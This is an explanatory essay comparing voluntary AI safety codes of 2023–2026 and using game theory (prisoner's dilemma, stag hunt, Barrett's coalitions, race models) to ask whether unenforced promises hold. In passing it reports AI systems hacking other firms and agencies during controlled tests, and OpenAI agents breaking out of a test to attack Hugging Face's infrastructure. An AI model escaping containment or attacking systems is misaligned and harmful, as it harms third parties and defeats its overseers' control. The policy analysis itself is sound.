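# Can a voluntary AI code of conduct work without an enforcer?

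## The voluntary codes, who signed them, and the two objections

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of safety commitments for the most capable AI systems. Companies had made similar promises in Washington in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, and a British charity published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December after talks convened by King Charles III. None of the five codes creates a legal duty or gives a regulator the power to fine a company for ignoring it. People disagree about whether such promises can restrain companies that compete with one another.

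A voluntary code is a published set of commitments that companies, and sometimes governments, accept without a legal duty to keep them. "Voluntary" means that nobody has to sign, and "non-binding" means that a signatory breaks no law merely by going back on its word. A commercial contract, for example, is voluntary to enter but binding once agreed. The AI codes are both voluntary and non-binding, although a company that misleads customers or investors about its promises may break other laws.

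An enforcer is a body with the power to detect a breach and penalize whoever committed it. Verification means only that someone other than the promiser checks whether the promise is kept. An enforcer needs verification, but an outside auditor can verify without being an enforcer if the auditor's only power is to report faults to the company's board.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In November 2023, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* used "frontier" in much this sense, to cover highly capable general-purpose models, and some specialised ones, that match or exceed the most advanced then in existence. As the technology advances, a developer that doesn't improve its models can stop being a frontier developer. Not every signatory of the codes is a frontier developer in the strict sense.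 Nvidia, for example, matters mostly because it makes the chips that the others use to train their models.

### The White House accord

The accord came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their systems hacked other firms, and even government agencies, during supposedly controlled tests, according to *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, an AFP explainer published by CNA. Six companies signed the document, which is under 400 words long, and more than thirty people had dinner with Trump that evening.

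Its core is four layers of control, described in a National Law Review commentary. A company first sets up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The areas of concern are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that faults get fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check independently. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems the auditors found. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

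Under the accord's third layer, an auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the passages that appear in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord contains no outside standard for what a company should intend, so an auditor could truthfully pass a developer with weak controls, as long as those controls work the way the developer designed them.

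The accord has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no government certification, as the National Law Review points out. It also has no rules on who counts as independent, what an auditor must test, what the board committee must do about a serious finding, or whether anyone outside the company sees the report. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that description carries no legal weight.

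The signatories' first reactions varied. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a significant positive step" that every major American laboratory had committed itself to controls and audits. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start". Elon Musk of xAI said that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". That is not quite accurate, since the third layer requires an outside evaluator, but his remark does fit the accord's provision that the company chooses that evaluator.

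On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and put dates to some of this. CNA, carrying a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor, and to announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same January date to review compliance with the accord. (The White House list of those present has SpaceX where xAI had signed in September; Musk runs both.)

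*UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse's news item for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls these dates "binding deadlines" and credits the news site Semafor. The White House's own wording does not support "binding". It says the companies "agreed" to the December steps, "committed" to the January standards, and only "will aim" at the board review. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, would follow a missed date. The task force has begun to do part of a supervisor's job by setting a timetable and calling the companies in, but it has no stated power to act when a company falls behind.

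### Four other codes

The oldest of the five codes dates from July 2023, under President Joe Biden. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* describes promises to test systems for security inside and outside the company, make progress on sharing information, and develop technology that detects AI-generated content. The commitments contained no explicit rules and mostly concerned future work. FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* reports that Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024.

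In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are more exact. Each promised to publish a safety framework: its own policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model shows them. Each also promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not bring below them. Among the five codes this is the only one with a condition under which a company has to stop, and every company writes the condition for itself. (How far companies kept the promises of 2023 and 2024 is a question of its own, with a mixed record.)

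The Paris Call came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026. His office, the Élysée, published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch foreign ministry published the same text, with a list of signatories, as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers promised to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All parties agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to share warnings of serious incidents.

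The Paris text is firmer in some places than in others. The signatories support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". But they commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. That goes beyond anything in the White House accord, but its force depends on the country, because a company has nothing to comply with where no authority has set a standard. A mechanism for shutting a model down also does not establish when to use it, and Stanciuc (2026) notes the absence of shared risk limits in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

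Accounts of who signed in Paris conflict. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI, while the Government of the Netherlands lists nine countries and nine companies, without Sakana AI. The Dutch list is more reliable because it is an official record and because Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, also includes Japan among the endorsing governments, which Stanciuc does not. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

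Canada's government did sign the declaration. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar there, told Global News that he had no objection to its content, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". The French AI safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

The Dumfries House Principles are the most general of the five. They began with a meeting in September 2026 at the King's Foundation's house in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity for relations between Europe and the United States, then worked out the text in confidential talks. ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) gives all ten principles. Several state values: AI is an essential engine of human progress, it should serve people and the environment, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it should widen access to education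 and to satisfying work. Others are closer to duties. Developers should rigorously test capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm, and a human should remain responsible for decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone medical care or freedom. Individuals, companies and states that hold power over AI should be accountable for it.

News reports differ on whether companies signed the text or only helped to write it. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, refers to signatories and names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says the companies agreed to the principles. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says Ditchley "developed" the guidelines with the companies. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces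 10 principles for human-centred AI*, says they were "drawn up with" the companies. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), says company representatives were "on hand" as Ditchley published the text, and does not mention a signature. Only Faisal (2026), writing for a small technology site in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, addresses the point directly, reporting that the five-page document has no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism.

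People from these companies probably helped with the draft and backed the result in public, but probably no company signed it, as six did at the White House. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind certainly backed it, praising the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions of value. Ditchley's stated aim was a human-centred approach, not a system of regulation, so the lack of an enforcer was deliberate.

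| Code | What companies undertake | Who accepted it | Large absentees | How specific | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Security testing, information sharing, tools to detect AI-generated content | Sixteen companies on FedScoop's list, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | xAI, Mistral AI, all Chinese developers | Low: aims for future work, no explicit rules | No stated consequence |
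| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | A published safety framework, risk thresholds, no development or deployment above them | Sixteen companies at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI | DeepSeek; Nvidia at first | Medium: a clear duty to publish, but each company sets its own thresholds | No stated consequence |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | President Trump; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon, all developers outside the United States | Medium: four defined layers, with dates since December, but no test standards | No penalty; consequences of a missed date unknown |
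| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Disclosure of risks, shutdown mechanisms, support for evaluation, incident warnings | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, the UK; Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | The United States, China; Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Mixed: some firm duties, many qualifiers, no shared risk limits | No penalty of its own; national authorities may have theirs |
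| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | Ten principles on safety, human responsibility and fair shares | No signature list according to Faisal; people from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI took part | Meta, xAI and Chinese developers, none of which the reports name | Low: values and limits | No stated consequence |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in all five rows, and then only if taking part in the Dumfries talks counts. Google is missing from the Paris row, and Microsoft from the White House accord. Meta accepted the three codes of 2023, 2024 and September 2026 but neither of the later two. The only Chinese developer listed is Zhipu AI, in Seoul. The codes amount to less than their number suggests because each covers a different group of companies and a different list of commitments.

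### Three gaps

"No teeth" is the usual complaint about all of this, and it runs together three complaints that have different remedies.

One objection is that nobody will punish a breach. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked about the White House accord in comments to AFP: "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" Judging by the five texts, nobody will. Barbry also said, however, that such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", least of all while calls for regulation grow louder. A company that breaks its word may lose customers, staff or the goodwill of legislators, but that depends on how other people react, and no one has the job of penalizing the company.

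Another objection is that nobody outside the company may learn of a breach. Even heavy fines would change little if breaches stayed hidden. The White House accord does more about this than the other codes because it requires an external auditor, but the company picks and pays the auditor, and the report can stay with the board. The National Law Review concludes that the public may have to rely on the companies' own account of whether they passed. The Paris Call is stronger on publication but weaker on who does the checking. Vague duties make the problem worse because they are hard to check. An inspector could establish whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December much more easily than whether it observed the Dumfries principle that prudence at the frontier is common sense.

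Some companies and countries also never joined. This gap would remain even if every signatory kept every promise under strict inspection. Google and Meta would still be outside the Paris Call, and every developer in China would still be outside the White House accord. Penalties for members don't close the gap and may even widen it, since a company that expects a fine for breaking a code has a reason not to sign.

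Martin-Bariteau's complaint that the Paris Call has "no teeth" and no people "to do the follow-ups" covers the first two gaps. A Canadian regulator could close both for companies within its reach, but it could not inspect a laboratory in a country that refused to cooperate. Conversely, every frontier developer in the world could sign a code that no outsider can check. Proposals to "add enforcement" therefore need to specify whom the code would be enforced against and on what evidence.

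### The supporters' case, and two objections to it

Supporters of voluntary codes argue first that they can be agreed quickly. The signatories of the White House accord had dated milestones nine weeks after the dinner, and the Dumfries talks took about three months. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a global agreement on AI, but leaders would not ratify it until the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, ABC News reports. If the danger lies in models that companies will train before then, even a weak code may help more than a strong treaty.

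They also value flexibility. The companies know things about their systems that regulators do not, and the systems change quickly, so a law that prescribed particular safeguards could soon be out of date. The National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests would stay relevant longer than a rule on how to build an AI model. But such a duty need not be voluntary. A legislature could impose it and leave the technical detail to companies and evaluators, and the commentary treats the accord as a possible model for such a law.

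Codes can also produce shared standards. Under the accord, the companies are to meet regularly to develop them. In Paris, the parties agreed on a standard format for publishing results and on a public repository, which could eventually hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and risk assessments. If they build it, outsiders could compare developers' claims instead of judging each company's warnings by that company's own standards. A future regulator could use the shared standards too.

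Another hope is that voluntary codes prepare the way for law. The accord includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Companies that have already hired auditors and set up board committees would find a statute easier to accept, and legislators would have existing practices to copy. But the accord can also be read as an attempt to prevent legislation. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet that covered it approvingly, said the accord was partly meant to avoid "the heavy hand of regulation".

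The free-rider objection is that safety work burdens the company that does it, while much of the benefit goes to everybody. The company has to spend money on staff and computing time, give an auditor access to its secrets, and release its products later. If careful companies prevent a serious accident, a careless rival is also protected from the accident and from the public anger and emergency legislation that would have followed. That rival is a free rider, because it benefits from the others' restraint without exercising any itself. It may have refused to sign the code, or it may have signed, accepted the praise and done little, which is the easier position as long as nobody verifies compliance. Companies that see this happening have less reason to continue their own safety work. On this view, a code without an enforcer starts with its most willing members and then loses even those, as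 each notices that the others are saving money at its expense.

The other objection is that a developer that slows down risks losing ground to those that do not. This competitive-pause problem applies most strongly to a halt, the largest thing a safety code could ask for. Suppose that a frontier developer finds a dangerous ability in a model and stops training until it has a remedy. Its rivals keep releasing models, win its customers, hire its impatient researchers and gain experience that it lacks when it starts again. No developer therefore wants to pause first, even if all of them would prefer that all slowed down. The problem differs from free riding because the rivals need not gain any safety from the pause; the prospect of losing the market to them is enough to deter a developer from pausing. Some developers add a moral argument that if the most careful company stops, a less careful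 one will lead, and the world may be worse off. The argument counts against a unilateral pause, which one developer undertakes whatever the others do. It is weaker against a conditional pause, which begins or continues only if named others halt as well, but a developer that relies on such a condition has to know whether the others have really stopped.

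## Game theory: when a promise without an enforcer is kept

A numerical example makes the free-rider objection precise. Suppose that six frontier developers each decide whether to restrain themselves, which means testing for longer, releasing later and not doing the riskiest training runs. Restraint lowers a developer's own profit by 3.5 units. But it also makes a serious accident less likely, which is worth 1 unit to every developer, including the one that restrains itself. If all six restrain themselves, each gains 6 from the added safety and loses 3.5 in profit, for a net gain of 2.5. If one does not restrain itself while the other five do, it gains 5 and loses nothing. If none of them do, each gets 0.

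| Other developers that restrain themselves | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |

In every row, a developer is 2.5 better off carrying on, which game theorists call defecting. A developer that restrains itself creates 6 units of safety, but 5 of them go to its rivals, so it gives up 3.5 to get 1 back. Because defecting is better whatever the others do, all six defect and get 0, although each would prefer the 2.5 it would get if they all restrained themselves.

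Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate rooms. Each confesses because doing so shortens his own sentence whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. *Ninguém freia sozinho* (2026), a column in the Brazilian magazine Exame, applies the dilemma to the AI companies. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reaches the same conclusion without game theory.

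An enforcer could fix this with a fine of more than 2.5. If it caught only one breach in four, the fine would have to exceed 10. The voluntary codes have no enforcer, so they need an equally strong deterrent from another source. That might be retaliation, if the developers meet again, or the risk of harm to the reckless developer itself, if that risk is high enough.

### When the developers meet again

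Suppose the six face the same choice every quarter, and each promises to restrain itself as long as everyone has done so. After a single breach, all six defect forever. This threat, known as a grim trigger, needs no court or regulator because the rivals punish the breach themselves.

Whether a developer keeps its promise depends on the weight *w* it gives to next quarter's payoff compared with this quarter's. With a weight of 0.9, for example, a gain of 10 next quarter counts as much as a gain of 9 now. A developer that keeps its promise expects 2.5 each quarter, for a weighted total of 2.5 + 2.5*w* + 2.5*w*² + … = 2.5/(1 − *w*). One that breaks it gets 5 now and 0 in every later quarter. Keeping the promise is at least as good when 2.5/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5, which means *w* ≥ 0.5.

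Suppose a breach stays hidden for four quarters. The cheat collects 5 in each of them before the others react, for a total of 5(1 + *w* + *w*² + *w*³), or 5(1 − *w*⁴)/(1 − *w*). Keeping the promise yields 2.5/(1 − *w*), which is at least as much when *w*⁴ ≥ 0.5, so the weight must be at least about 0.84.

Both results follow the rule that, to deter a breach, the quarter in which the others retaliate has to carry at least half the weight of the present one. Ordinary commercial impatience rarely reduces the weight below half. A company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year would still be deterred even if its breach stayed hidden for seven years. The prospect that the game will soon end could reduce it further, because the weight also includes the chance that there will be a next quarter. A developer that expects somebody to win the race before its breach comes to light has little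 reason to fear discovery.

A final prize weakens the threat further, because a breach can help a developer win it, and a winner may not care whether its beaten rivals still cooperate. With a weight of 0.9 and quick detection, a promise-keeper in the example expects 25 and a cheat 5, a comfortable margin of 20. If cheating also raised the chance of a prize worth 1,000 by two percentage points, the margin would be gone. A known finishing date is even worse. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the last quarter, so nobody can threaten anything in the quarter before it, and the cooperation unravels back to the start. (Race models with a winner and a finish line take up this case directly.)

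Even without a prize, a firm can gain by cheating if its rival discovers it late. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady pace. The firms can keep to that pace or race ahead of it. If firms see each other's progress only at deployment, after a delay, one can race in secret for the length of that delay. Its rival then retaliates by racing too, but the cheat keeps its lead and earns more from it until a disaster ends both firms' profits. At intermediate levels of danger, joint restraint can last only if the delay does not exceed a certain length.

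Fudenberg and Koh conclude that an evaluator who works inside a company and can see its unreleased models shortens the delay, so firms may gain by committing to let one in. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed such evaluators twelve days before the paper's date, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a commentary by the law firm Holland & Knight. The evaluator would not need the power to fine anyone, because in a repeated game the rivals impose the penalty themselves. But the rivals have to learn what the evaluator finds. A report that goes only to the company's own board, as one under the White House accord may, would not shorten the delay.

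### Would the others really retaliate?

The grim trigger also has a credibility problem. After a breach, the six developers get 0 forever, but they know they could get 2.5 again by forgiving the cheat. Their executives talk to one another, so they could agree to do that. It is hard to see why they would keep up a punishment that hurts them all, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep its promise.

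The economist Scott Barrett made this problem central to his theory of treaties between states. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998), a threat counts only if those who have to carry it out would not rather renegotiate. He replaces the grim trigger with a milder rule called Getting-Even. Under this rule, a state that cheats must cooperate alone for as long as it cheated, while the others defect, and then everyone starts again. The six-developer example is his model with one set of numbers.

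In the example, the repentant developer would get −2.5 for a quarter and each of the five punishers would get 1. This punishment is harsh enough to deter cheating, but the punishers would prefer to forgive at once, because they would then get 2.5 each. If the industry had only four developers, each punisher would still get 1, but full cooperation would bring each only 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so they would prefer to punish. With five developers, full cooperation would bring each 1.5, so they would again prefer to forgive. Four is therefore the largest number of developers for which everybody's restraint can rest on a threat that the others would want to carry out.

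Barrett's requirement may be too strict for companies. Rivals that distrust one another may not renegotiate after a breach, and competition law may stop them from trying. A developer may also resume racing because it has lost confidence in the others, without meaning to punish anyone. Still, anyone who relies on retaliation to sustain a code needs to explain why companies would keep retaliating when it costs them money.

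### Why only four join

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states. A treaty can still hold if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it, given what the others would do if that member left. So far all six developers have been party to the agreement, and the danger was that one would cheat. Barrett also asks what happens if nobody ever cheats but everybody is free not to sign.

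In the 1998 version, countries first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose together whether to act, and always do what they have agreed, while each outsider does what is best for itself. With the numbers for the six developers, three signatories would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 from restraint, so they would not restrain themselves. Four would each get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one of the four left, the other three would abandon restraint and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0, so it stays. The two outsiders each get 4 without restraining themselves, and one that joined would get only 1.5.

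Only the coalition of four is stable. In a coalition of five, each member gets 1.5, but a member that leaves gets 4 because it can count on the other four to carry on. In a coalition of six, leaving raises a member's payoff from 2.5 to 5.

*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, describes the mechanism as a carrot and a stick. The carrot is that members do more when somebody joins, and the stick is that they do less when somebody leaves, although doing less hurts them too. In the six-developer example, the stick works only when there are four members, because that is the only size at which one departure makes the others stop.

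The four restrained developers share a gain of 2 and the two free riders share 8, so each developer would rather be a free rider. Barrett's model doesn't in general determine which ones will be. If they decide in turn, however, the first two refuse and the last four have to join. A developer that announces early and firmly that it will never sign may be trying to secure a place as a free rider.

Barrett's most uncomfortable result concerns how much such agreements achieve. In his model the stable coalition is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit to one player. Varying the cost in the six-developer example gives this:

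| Cost of restraint | Gain to each if all six restrain | Stable coalition | Total gain reached, out of the total possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 9 out of 27 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 10.5 out of 21 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 10 out of 15 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 7.5 out of 9 |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 out of 3 |

All six developers join only when there is little to gain. When restraint requires little sacrifice and brings a large benefit, it is worthwhile for two developers even if nobody else joins, so the other four stay out. A code with many signatories may therefore require little of them, and wide membership alone is weak evidence that an agreement changes behaviour.

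Barrett's model bears on the companies and countries that never joined the AI codes. It assumes that signatories are perfectly honest, yet only four of six players join, so better auditing of members would not bring in the other two. His remedy is to penalize staying outside. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade between members and non-members, and Barrett credits that threat with deterring free riders. An AI code could copy this only if its members controlled something that outsiders need.

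Barrett warned against applying his results carelessly to other settings. Firms that may lawfully cooperate can write a contract that a court can enforce, an option states lack, while firms that the law forbids to cooperate may be unable to negotiate openly. AI companies are somewhere in between. A government could compel them, but Holland & Knight points out that an agreement among competitors to slow down raises serious problems under American antitrust law.

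### Promises that depend on a head count

A minimum-participation clause is another way to bring in reluctant members. The agreement takes effect only once a stated number have joined. If the six developers set the number at six, a developer that refuses gets 0 instead of 2.5, so free riding seems impossible and, in theory, all six sign.

But suppose that five have signed and the sixth holds out. The five get 0 each if they respect the clause and do nothing, but 1.5 each if they waive it and restrain themselves anyway. A holdout that expects them to waive it will therefore wait and collect 5. A threshold of four avoids this problem because three developers that restrained themselves without a fourth would lose money. Barrett accordingly treats the size of his stable coalition as the minimum participation that a treaty can credibly require.

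A higher threshold can work if it is binding. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* treats the threshold as a choice that countries make before they decide whether to sign. Even countries with every incentive to free-ride would accept a binding threshold because it binds the others too. Barrett noticed, however, that most treaties end up with more members than their minimum-participation clauses require, and he suspected that the clauses mainly help countries to coordinate. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) similarly presents them as a response to uncertainty about whether other states are willing to cooperate.

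A conditional pause, in which one developer stops if the other five do, is a clause of this kind. It protects the developer from stopping alone, which answers the competitive-pause objection for the first day. But on the second day, each of the six again gains 2.5 by quietly restarting. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* describes the same problem for two countries that promise to match each other's efforts. If both are free to go back on the promise, the pledging stage is "cheap talk" and they end up where they would have been without it. A conditional pause therefore still needs retaliation or a shared fear of disaster to last.

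### Is six a small number?

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in a 1965 book that small groups provide shared benefits for themselves more readily than large ones. In a small group, each member keeps a larger share of the benefit it creates, and the others notice if it stops contributing. Sometimes one member gains so much that it will provide the benefit alone. In the example, a developer would do this only if its own restraint were worth more than 3.5 to it, as it might be for a market leader with the most to lose from a public backlash. Olson argued that large groups usually need selective incentives, which are rewards that only contributors receive.

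This argument seems to fit frontier AI well. Six companies signed the White House accord, and the Associated Press names only four whose representatives were present when the Dumfries House Principles came out. In a group this small, executives can watch one another and complain in person.

Barrett's 1998 paper formally proves Olson's idea, but the result is less reassuring because how small a group must be depends on the ratio of cost to benefit. For some problems three players are too many, and for others 200 are few enough. With the numbers used here, only four of the six developers would form a stable coalition. If the industry grew to sixty developers and each one's restraint were still worth 1 to everyone, the stable coalition would still have four members, and the other 56 would free-ride.

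### If recklessness endangers the reckless

All of this assumes that a company gains by defecting. That may be false for the most serious risks, because a company that loses control of a powerful model could be among the victims.

One change turns the example into a different game. Suppose an accident will reduce every developer's payoff by 3 unless all six hold back. If all hold back, each still gets 2.5, while a lone defector now gets 5 − 3 = 2, so no developer gains by defecting alone. But if even one other developer defects, the accident happens regardless, and defecting is again better by 2.5. The game has two stable outcomes: all six hold back and get 2.5 each, or all six defect and get −3 each.

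Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. Hunters can bring down a stag if all of them stay at their posts, but each can also leave to catch a hare alone. Each hunter wants to stay as long as the others do, but not after they have gone. A promise can work without a penalty here because a developer that believes the others will keep their word wants to keep its own.

The game changes only if a developer loses more in an accident than the 2.5 it saves by defecting. If it lost only 2, a lone defector would get 3 and the prisoner's dilemma would return. The loss can also be uncertain. For a company that would lose 30 in a disaster, recklessness is no longer worthwhile once it raises the chance of disaster by more than about eight percentage points.

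Even when "trust suffices", a developer may need a lot of it. With a loss of 3, it gains only 0.5 by holding back if all five others do too, and gives up 2.5 otherwise. It therefore needs to be at least 83 per cent sure that all five will keep their word, or about 96 per cent sure of each if it judges them separately. With a loss of 10, about 76 per cent confidence in each is enough. A developer needs less trust when the accident would be worse, and an outside evaluator who can vouch for the others supplies some of it.

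Fudenberg and Koh find both kinds of game in their model of two firms, depending on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety research. They assume that the firms care only about profits and that a disaster would end profits for both, so their results don't rely on conscience. In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Joint restraint can't last in this example if their index of danger is below 0.5. All-out racing is not an equilibrium if the index is above 1, because a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

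Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are stable, as in the stag hunt. At 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. This difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the firms racing when each expects the other to race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Faster progress in safety research and more patient owners make restraint easier to sustain.

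*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies the same reasoning to governments. It models two states that either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, or pause. The outcome depends on how much worse losing control would be than winning, how much the winner gains over the loser, how far apart the two states are, and how sure they are that the technology is possible. If the feared catastrophe is bad enough, both pause without any agreement. Within a range of less severe catastrophes, they would pause if each trusted the other.

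They also find an awkward case in which the leading state would pause but the one behind sees its chance and races. That cannot happen among six identical developers, and it means that a fear of disaster strong enough to restrain the leader may not restrain the others. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, although anyone can check the algebra.)

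*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the prisoner's-dilemma reading. According to the paper, advocates of racing assume payoffs that make racing the better choice whatever the rival does. It argues that these payoffs are wrong because racing raises the risks, brings less than its advocates hope and provokes the rival into racing too.

### Which facts would settle it

Whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends largely on who an accident harms. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused some training and slowed its wider development, so it bore some of the harm itself. But the first victim was an outsider, as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma, and Exame's columnist likewise treats harm to third parties as the normal case.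 An accident that destroyed the developer or shut down the whole industry would fit the assurance game much better. Under the payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players do better than two safe ones until an unsafe player's own risk of ruin passes about 13 per cent.

It also matters whether each company adds a little to the harm or one careless company could cause it alone. Harms from fraud and minor hacking add up, so every developer that holds back helps a little, but each is tempted to leave the restraint to others. A single model that escapes control, however, could cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That division seems sensible, and it suggests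 that companies might keep a promise to share warnings or use common tests long after abandoning a promise to slow down.

Cooperation without an enforcer can also depend on whether people know where the danger begins. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) models researchers who follow ethical norms without any law behind them, and an agreement succeeds only if a large enough share of participants contributes. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that a known threshold for climate catastrophe can make cooperation self-interested for a large emitter that expects enough others to cooperate. If nobody knows where the threshold lies, the game becomes more like a prisoner's dilemma. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports laboratory evidence that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation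 than no threshold.

AI is probably in the uncertain condition. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own limit, and no measurement has shown that disaster lies just beyond any of them. Research that located the danger would partly replace an enforcer, because it would give each developer a selfish reason to stop in the same place. Barrett has argued in a talk on climate pledges that the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination. If that is also true for AI, turning the problem into one of coordination would be very valuable.

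The size of the final prize is just as uncertain. Many in the industry believe that the first company with a fully self-improving model will gain a permanent lead, which would make retaliation useless. A Mint columnist doubts this in *Data-centre slowdown*, arguing that the leader might get a month or two, but that the lead has changed hands regularly and competitors hire each other's staff. If the columnist is right, developers will keep interacting, so breaking a promise will still have consequences.

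But companies act on their beliefs about these facts, and those beliefs differ. Suppose five of the six developers expect to lose 10 if there is an accident, and the sixth expects to lose only 1. The sixth expects 4 from carrying on and 2.5 from restraint, so it carries on. Because only unanimous restraint could prevent the accident, it will now happen whatever the other five do. They are back in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agreement would hold among at best four of them.

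## Race models and arguments: what happens when one developer pauses

The six developers could only hold back or carry on, and their game mostly had no winner. In a race model, one developer can finish first, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built such a model at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They assume that the first true AI will be so powerful that every team badly wants to finish first.

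### Racing to the precipice

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the losers' precautions don't reduce the risk of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

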